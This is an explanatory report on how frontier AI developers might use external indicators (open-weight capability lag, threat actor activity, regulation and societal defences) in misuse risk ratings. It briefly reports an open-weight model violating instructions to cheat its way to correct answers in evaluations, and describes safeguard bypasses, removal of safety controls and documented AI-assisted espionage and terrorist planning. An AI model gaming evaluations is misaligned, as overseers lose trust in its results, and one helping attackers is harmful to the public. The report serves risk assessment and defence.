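# External indicators in frontier AI risk ratings: open-weight parity, threat actors, regulation and societal defences

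## What an external indicator is and how a developer rates risk

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds some of the most capable AI models. These companies rate how much each model could contribute to severe harm, such as a crippling cyberattack or a biological weapon, and use the rating to decide how closely to guard the model. Most of the evidence comes from tests of the model itself, but part of the risk depends on conditions the company does not control: which other models people can download, what hostile groups are attempting, what the law requires, and how well hospitals, banks and software makers can withstand an attack. An external indicator is a tracked measurement of such a condition.

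Suppose a developer has a model that can find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. The developer sells access only to vetted customers, filters out requests that look like attacks, and rates the remaining risk as low. Then another company publishes a similarly capable model for anyone to download. The developer's own model is the same as before. Should its risk rating change, and if so, in which direction?

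In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own, and offered it only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

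Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside measurements of GLM-5.3 matter, and they put the model somewhat behind the leaders. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an openly available model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, places it where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. "Comparable" therefore means close enough to matter to an attacker, but not equal.

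When a similar model is freely available, more people have a capable attack tool, so it may seem that the developer should raise its risk rating. But the developer's own model then gives an attacker less additional help, which seems to justify a lower rating. The right choice depends on what the rating describes.

### How developers rate a model

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse, suspend accounts and tighten filters quickly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests,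 and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model. Developers filter inputs and outputs, restrict access, protect the weights from theft, and train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI relied partly on access limits when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, in November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first, because attackers might misuse it.

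A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would pose severe risk, and compare their test results with these thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer usually starts by asking whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it does, the developer asks whether the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is low enough to go ahead. To decide, it considers the model's abilities, the safeguards and society's ability to absorb an attack.

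The published labels can be confusing because many of them describe only what the model can do. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability Critical, up from High for the previous version, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Microsoft similarly grades capabilities from low to critical. Outsiders can't tell from any of these grades how much risk remains once the filters and access limits are in place.

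A risk rating is the level, such as very low, low or high, that a developer assigns to a risk. A careful developer assigns one rating before counting safeguards and another, the residual rating, after counting them. A competitor's release cannot change what the developer's own model can do, so it should not change a rating based only on capability. Whether it should change the residual rating is an open question.

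Companies in many industries keep their ratings in a risk register, a list that gives each risk an owner, a rating, controls and indicators. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for AI developers. Each entry would name the person responsible, give the risk level before and after safeguards for the company's riskiest model, and set out a plan of action. It would also list key risk indicators, which are measurements the company watches for signs that the risk is rising or falling.

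Campos and colleagues pair each indicator threshold with a required strength of safeguards. In their hypothetical example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have a stated level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They concede that such numerical links are still hard to establish.

An external indicator could change even if the developer kept its models and conduct the same for six months. A Cybench score is an internal indicator, because the developer measures it on its own model. Security metrics, such as the number of employees who can access the weights, and process measures, such as the number of overdue tests, are also internal.

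By the end of 2025, few companies had promised to monitor changes in external risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave ten of them 10% or less for such monitoring. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for drawing on information that does not depend on the model under test. Meta received 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. The grades cover only published commitments, so some companies may track more than they have promised. Still, the gap is odd, because attackers can acquire better tools and methods while a model stays the same, and its existing safeguards may then be too weak.

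### The parts of misuse risk

Safety engineers commonly define risk by the probability and severity of harm, a definition that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take from an international safety standard and apply to frontier AI. For deliberate misuse, splitting the probability into parts makes it easier to see where outside events enter:

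**expected harm = number of capable actors who try × chance of success with the help available × damage per success, less what defences stop**

Expected harm here means the average harm over a year. An actor, short for threat actor, is a person, group or state that might deliberately use or steal a model to do harm. Success means producing a working attack, even if defences then block or contain it.

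The formula is crude because it averages over actors as different as state hacking units and amateurs, and because its factors affect one another. Good defences, for example, deter some people from attempting an attack. A developer would do better to apply the formula separately to each kind of actor and attack. An average also hides the difference between many small losses and a small chance of catastrophe, which matters because safety frameworks exist mainly to address catastrophes.

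The developer controls some factors, meaning it can change them by its own decision. It can only influence others, because somebody else also has to act, and it can only observe the rest.

| Factor | The developer's hold | External indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors who try | Mostly observes | Threat actor activity |
| Chance of success: help from its own model | Controls | None; internal indicators cover this |
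| Chance of success: help from elsewhere | Observes | Open-weight parity |
| Damage per success | Mostly observes | Threat actor activity, societal defences |
| What defences stop | Influences | Societal defences |

The chance of success takes up two rows because an attacker can choose among tools. A model's uplift is how much using it increases that chance. A developer controls the uplift from its own model by deciding how capable to make it and how well to guard it, but it cannot control the uplift from a model that someone else runs on their own computer. Open-weight parity tracks how close downloadable models have come to the developer's own. Full capability parity means that another available model can do what the developer's model can do in a given risk area. Stronger filters on the developer's closed model then do little to lower an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker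 can use the other model instead.

Threat actor activity bears first on how many people attempt attacks. Campos and colleagues give the growing use of language models for cybercrime as an example of an external signal worth monitoring. A developer can ban the accounts of criminals it catches, but they can carry on with another model. Reports of real attacks also help show which targets attackers choose, and so how much damage they might do.

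Societal defences are protections that others run, such as software patching, screening of DNA orders and public health systems. A developer can make this work easier but cannot, for example, install a hospital's updates. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Bot Mutiny recounts that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to produce evidence of 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla began issuing fixes soon after it received the reports. The smaller figure may be more useful for the formula because it comes with a report of fixes, and finding a flaw protects nobody until users receive the fix.

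Regulatory change has no row of its own because a law can affect any of the factors in the table. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a rule also binds competitors, so it can strengthen safeguards on models a developer does not control. Other laws might deter attackers or fund better defences. Breaking a law also poses a risk to the company, separate from the danger to the public.

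### What a comparable release changes

The release of a capable open-weight model affects this formula through both attackers and defenders. People whom a closed developer's vetting would have turned away can now make an attempt, and their attempts are more likely to work. Defenders can use the same model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai itself launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. The low cost of running such a model could allow regular scanning at firms that could not afford it before.

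In a hypothetical example, 200 capable actors attempt a certain attack each year, 1% of them succeed, each success would do $50 million of damage without defences, and defences stop 40% of that damage. Expected harm is then 200 × 0.01 × $50 million × 0.6, or $60 million a year. After the release, 300 actors try and 1.5% succeed, so the expected damage before defences rises from $100 million to $225 million a year. If defenders use the new model to stop 60% of that damage, expected harm still rises to $90 million. If they stop 80%, it falls to $45 million. Defences would have to stop about 73% of the damage, up from 40%, to keep expected harm at $60 million.

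Timing makes defence harder. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and persuade many people to install it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. The argument for giving defenders a model early is that they can do some of this work before attackers have a model as good.

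Events in October 2026 show how hard it is to tell from outside whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun calling "Black October". The number of disclosures rises when either attackers or defenders get better at finding flaws. Lambert took the reported strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. The strain could equally mean that the teams have no capacity left for the next wave. To tell which, a developer would need to know how quickly fixes are reaching users and how many of the flaws attackers exploited first.

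Even a good answer would give only the total harm. In the example where harm rises to $90 million, the part that depends on this developer's model may well have shrunk, because an attacker blocked by its filters no longer needs to get past them. A rating of absolute risk, the total expected harm from models of this class, should then go up. A rating of marginal risk, the difference this one model makes compared with a stated baseline, could still go down.

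## Open-weight capability parity and how the lag is measured

How much a developer's model adds to an attacker's chance of success depends on what the attacker could download instead. A developer has to judge capability parity separately for each risk area, because two models may be about equally capable in cyberattack but differ widely in biology. An open-weight model has reached parity in cyberattack, for example, if people with the same skill, time and budget would complete the dangerous tasks about as often with it as with the developer's model.

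General benchmarks, which average over many kinds of test, can hide such differences. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only 95 days behind the closed leaders on general ability when its weights were released. The gap in cyberattack ability was much larger. US and British government testers gave the model 41 exercises in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one of the testers, called these results preliminary, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

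Parity in price or ease of use is separate from parity in capability, because price and ease of use affect how many people can use a model for harm, not what the model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used general index, at 60% of the price. A low price lets more people attempt an attack, or lets one attacker make many attempts. Closed models are often easier to use, because their customers only have to open an app, while the user of a large open model has to rent suitable machines or find a company that hosts it.

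### Score gaps and lags

The score gap and the lag are two common measures of the distance between open-weight and closed models. The score gap is the difference between their best scores on the same date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index can be used to measure both the score gap and the time lag between open-weight and closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, 11 points behind the two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 171. Epoch measured the lag from March and April, when the best closed models scored about 160.

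Eleven points mean little to anyone who doesn't know the index, so most people quote the lag. But the same lag represents a larger difference in ability when closed models are improving faster. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

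A lag also depends on when the clock stops. Raschka calculates it in two ways:

**lag at release = day the open weights came out − first day a closed model scored as high**

**current lag = today − first day a closed model scored as high**

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The current lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. A developer that checks the lag once a quarter could mistake this rise and fall for a trend.

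### What the measurements found

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the cyberattack capabilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually need an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out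 four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at cyberattacks even then. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months based on both parts together, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

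AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A skilled criminal who wants help with one difficult step needs a model that is good at narrow tasks, while an amateur who leaves everything to the model needs one that can finish a range. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on the narrow tasks than on the ranges.

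Other evaluators also tested GLM-5.2, so different tests can be compared on the same open model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered both cyberattack and general ability. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many general benchmarks.

| Who measured GLM-5.2 | What the tests covered | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
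|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The longest lag measured for one model is twice the shortest. The two measurements of general ability differ by more than two months, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in cyberattack than in general ability. So a developer can't estimate the cyberattack lag by applying a fixed adjustment to a general lag.

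Most of the apparent increase in the open-model lag between AISI's July study and Barry's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 comes from measuring the lag at different points. Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counted back from each open model's release. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scored above GPT-5.4, from March, and a little below GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. If closed models first passed its score in early April, the lag was a little over six months by mid-October but only about four and a half when the weights came out on 25 August, which is near the lower end of AISI's range.

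General measurements have mostly given shorter lags. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used other organisations' data to put the gap at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over two years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its results, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses, against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which put it about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was about six months behind. The measured lag depends as much on the choice of open model as on the choice of test, so a developer worried about misuse should measure it using whichever open model is best in the risk area, wherever that model comes from.

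### What can distort a reading

Developers can train a model towards well-known benchmarks, on purpose or because the questions have leaked into its training data, so that its scores rise faster than its abilities. One way to check for this is to compare results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions outsiders have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Some of that difference may be because the private tests cover harder or less familiar skills, but it is large enough to cast doubt on lag estimates based only on public benchmarks.

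GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

The conditions of a test can also favour one side. Z.ai adjusted the time limit on one hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, to each model's speed in producing text, according to noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). This is a fair way to compare skill, but a slow model would still take longer in a real attack. Testers also need to check how a model reached an answer before they count it, because GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some of Irregular's evaluations, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

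A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that foreign models made by unauthorised distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" and do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

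A test on real software helps settle such an argument, because a working attack cannot be an artefact of the benchmark. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 received security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. Regardless of how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the model clearly has practical attack skills. The experiment does not show that it equals the best closed models, which might do the same work faster or without the hint that a published fix provides.

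Skills also vary within a single area, and easy tests can't show this. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview at 99.5% on a school mathematics contest, both too close to full marks for the contest to distinguish the models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, so an average of the two tests would misstate the gap on each.

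Tests can underestimate an open-weight model. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, and says that it probably underestimates them slightly. Later training can make a much larger difference. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for building cyberattacks, and Z.ai wrote that cyber ability had developed faster than it expected. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had the starting point for a much stronger attack tool, though few outsiders have the data, skill and computing power to repeat what Z.ai did. A developer should treat a measurement at release as a minimum and repeat it when strong modified versions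 appear.

Attackers also need machines to run open weights, which can lengthen the lag. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few individuals own. An attacker who uses only a home computer faces a longer lag. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. Most attackers can rent hardware cheaply, however. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices, against about $85 with the two Claude models they came closest to matching. Hardware seems more likely to limit how many attacks someone can run at once than to prevent a single one.

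Unreleased closed models also affect the lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better internal models than their Chinese rivals, and that they often take months to release them. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the public lag is three months, but the company had the capability six months before the public could download it. A developer rating the risk of its own model should therefore measure the lag from that model, even if only its staff can use it.

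### Staged release of open weights

An open-weight developer can give defenders a head start by delaying the release of the weights. In a staged release, the developer announces the model, lets selected partners use it on its servers, and publishes the weights only after a period of testing and repair.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, only vetted security partners could use the most sensitive attack features, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner,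 a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

The weights came out on 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline, according to noze. This was eleven days after the announcement. Repairs often take longer than that to reach users, and the Firefox experiment exploited that delay. Once the weights were public, attackers could avoid Z.ai's access limits altogether, and Fasano and colleagues found that the model's own refusals were weak.

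A developer has two dates to record for a staged release. Selected partners had the capability from 14 August, and some might have misused it or lost control of their access. It was available to anyone from 25 August. Only the later date should be used to calculate open-weight lag, but the earlier one gives a developer a little time to retest its own safeguards and warn defenders.

### Forecasting a match for Claude Mythos Preview

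A developer can estimate when the public will have something similar to a closed model by adding a measured lag to the model's announcement date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months gives a window of 7 August to 7 November 2026. The longer lag AISI measured in 2025 would give 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027.

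AISI cautioned against reading its results this way. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed, and its July study could not show whether open models would repeat them. The forecast assumes that open models will repeat these jumps at the usual pace.

The developer has to decide what counts as a match before checking for one. Building an attack from a known flaw is a fairly low bar, equality on a broad cyber index is higher, and finishing a whole cyber range is higher still. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The level to match had therefore risen within weeks of the announcement.

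The forecast did well on the lowest bar. GLM-5.3's weights came out 140 days, or about 4.6 months, after Mythos Preview was announced. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the model came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of building attacks. GLM-5.3 had not caught up on the broader index. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave it 160 and Mythos Preview 165, the same gap as between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 also still trailed the leading closed models in Irregular's tests, although it finished some of the multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had usually stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones", so parity on the ranges would have required a large improvement in two months.

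Kimi K3.1 Pro was released three days before the window closed, and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from September, on general ability. That makes a match in cyberattack ability plausible, but Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of its 41 exercises, which is a good reason to wait for cyber tests before assuming one. By early December, the forecast had been right that a dangerous and roughly similar model would arrive, but full parity with Mythos Preview remained unproven. The early end of the window was the useful date for preparing defences, but a developer would have needed test results to claim that its own model no longer gave attackers anything extra.

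Extrapolating a trend in the lag is riskier than assuming the lag is constant. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the result seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

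### What parity can show about biological risk

Far fewer results are public for biology. AISI warns that its cyber study supports no conclusions about other capabilities. It also keeps the details of its most hazardous test tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot run them on a new open-weight model.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which involved knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI likewise found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted as much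 as a right one. This result therefore concerns safeguards and is no evidence of parity in ability.

The level that models have already reached may matter more than the lag. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models first outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in 2024. In another AISI study, non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and the odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those with only the internet. If open models are less than a year behind in biology too, they have probably passed the same expert level by now. A closed model that is six months ahead might then add little for an attacker who mainly needs explanations, but a good deal for one who needs help with a step that older models get wrong. In the *Trends Report*, for instance, models could retrieve DNA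 sequences but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering.

Even full parity on such tests could show only that an open model gives biological instructions as good as a closed model's, not that people would get equally far with them. A cyber test can end with a working attack, because the model can carry out every step on a computer, but in biology a person still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and notice what has gone wrong. To measure how far people get, researchers would have to give comparable groups of novices the open model, the closed model or only the internet, and compare how they do on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Without such results, a developer should record biological parity as unknown and not use the cyberattack lag in its place.

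## Threat actor activity as evidence of risk

A developer can learn from capability parity what an attacker could use, but not how many people want to do serious harm with it. Analysts commonly split a threat into intent, capability and opportunity. Intent is the wish to cause a particular kind of harm. Capability (the actor's, not the model's) is the skill, money, staff and equipment to carry it out. Opportunity is access to whatever else the attack needs, such as a model that will help, raw materials and an exposed target.

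Different evidence bears on intent, capability and opportunity. Propaganda and internal guides are evidence of intent. Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, studied such writings and found that the two groups think about the technology differently. A working laboratory or a record of successful break-ins is evidence of capability. Tests of chatbots bear only on opportunity, because their results don't depend on whether any terrorist has used a chatbot. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked.

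Intent is usually the hardest part to establish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons. One scientist was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and probably had samples of the virus. That is strong evidence of capability, but Anthropic does not assert that any of the five meant harm. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

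Anthropic adds that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated actor, since a careful one would hide it. A developer that waits for people to state harmful intent will therefore mostly find unsophisticated actors.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the three scores instead of multiplying them, so that a user who built a dangerous program by accident would still get investigators' attention. The total is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but it may not show which part of the threat it reflects. Expected harm also depends on a product, in which an actor with no intent contributes almost nothing, so a developer should not use the total as a probability in a risk calculation.

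### One strong actor can supply many weak ones

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai and Concordia AI, sorts the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users do not modify the weights and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single server with public software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build systems around it that carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

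The lower tiers matter even though few people can remove the safeguards from a very large model, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The supply of unsafe models therefore depends on whether anyone in the upper tiers is willing to share them, rather than on the average skill of attackers. In a 2026 test, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, found that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every terrorism-related request.

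Methods spread in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used AI to run most of an espionage campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of cyber actor it investigated, and free software reproduced much of it. A lone activist with stolen access keys had kept up attacks on several victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Jihadist groups also spread methods by giving their regional affiliates guidance on using AI, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's analysis *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

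The tiers still matter where an attack needs more than a model. For cyberattacks, a developer should assume that a method used by a professional team will reach amateurs. In biology, the gap between the tiers is likely to close more slowly because people still have to do the laboratory work themselves.

### Where the evidence comes from

Governments have the widest access to secret intelligence but publish little detail. A United Nations briefing to the Security Council in February 2026 warned of the Islamic State's growing use of advanced AI, along with drones and cryptocurrencies. Such a warning helps a developer decide which groups to watch, but it doesn't show how often those groups try to misuse AI or how often they succeed.

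Security firms investigate victims' systems, so they often know what attackers took, but not always whether a model helped them. AI developers can read the requests an actor sent to their own model but rarely see the rest of the operation. The two kinds of report are most useful together. For example, Microsoft described a method of theft through hotel networks in July 2026, and Anthropic's September report connected it to a Russian-speaking group that had been using Claude.

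Police cases provide names, dates and eventually evidence tested in court, but slowly. Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI. Two months later, ICCT noted that the details were still secret. Journalists can be faster. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025. This establishes that the cell used the chatbot, but not whether it would have managed without it.

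### Three documented cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and that Claude did much of the work itself. The group had the intent, capability and opportunity to carry out the attack.

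A second group, based in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name an organisation behind the group. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, since its members returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that do not depend on Claude. The case is good evidence of intent and of some engineering skill, but weaker evidence of how much Claude helped.

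HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a Cambridge study in which Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They told her that both of the movement's factions used AI to plan attacks, support their weapons work and review missions afterwards. Members described real improvements, but when one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some former members also said that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI has remained conventional.

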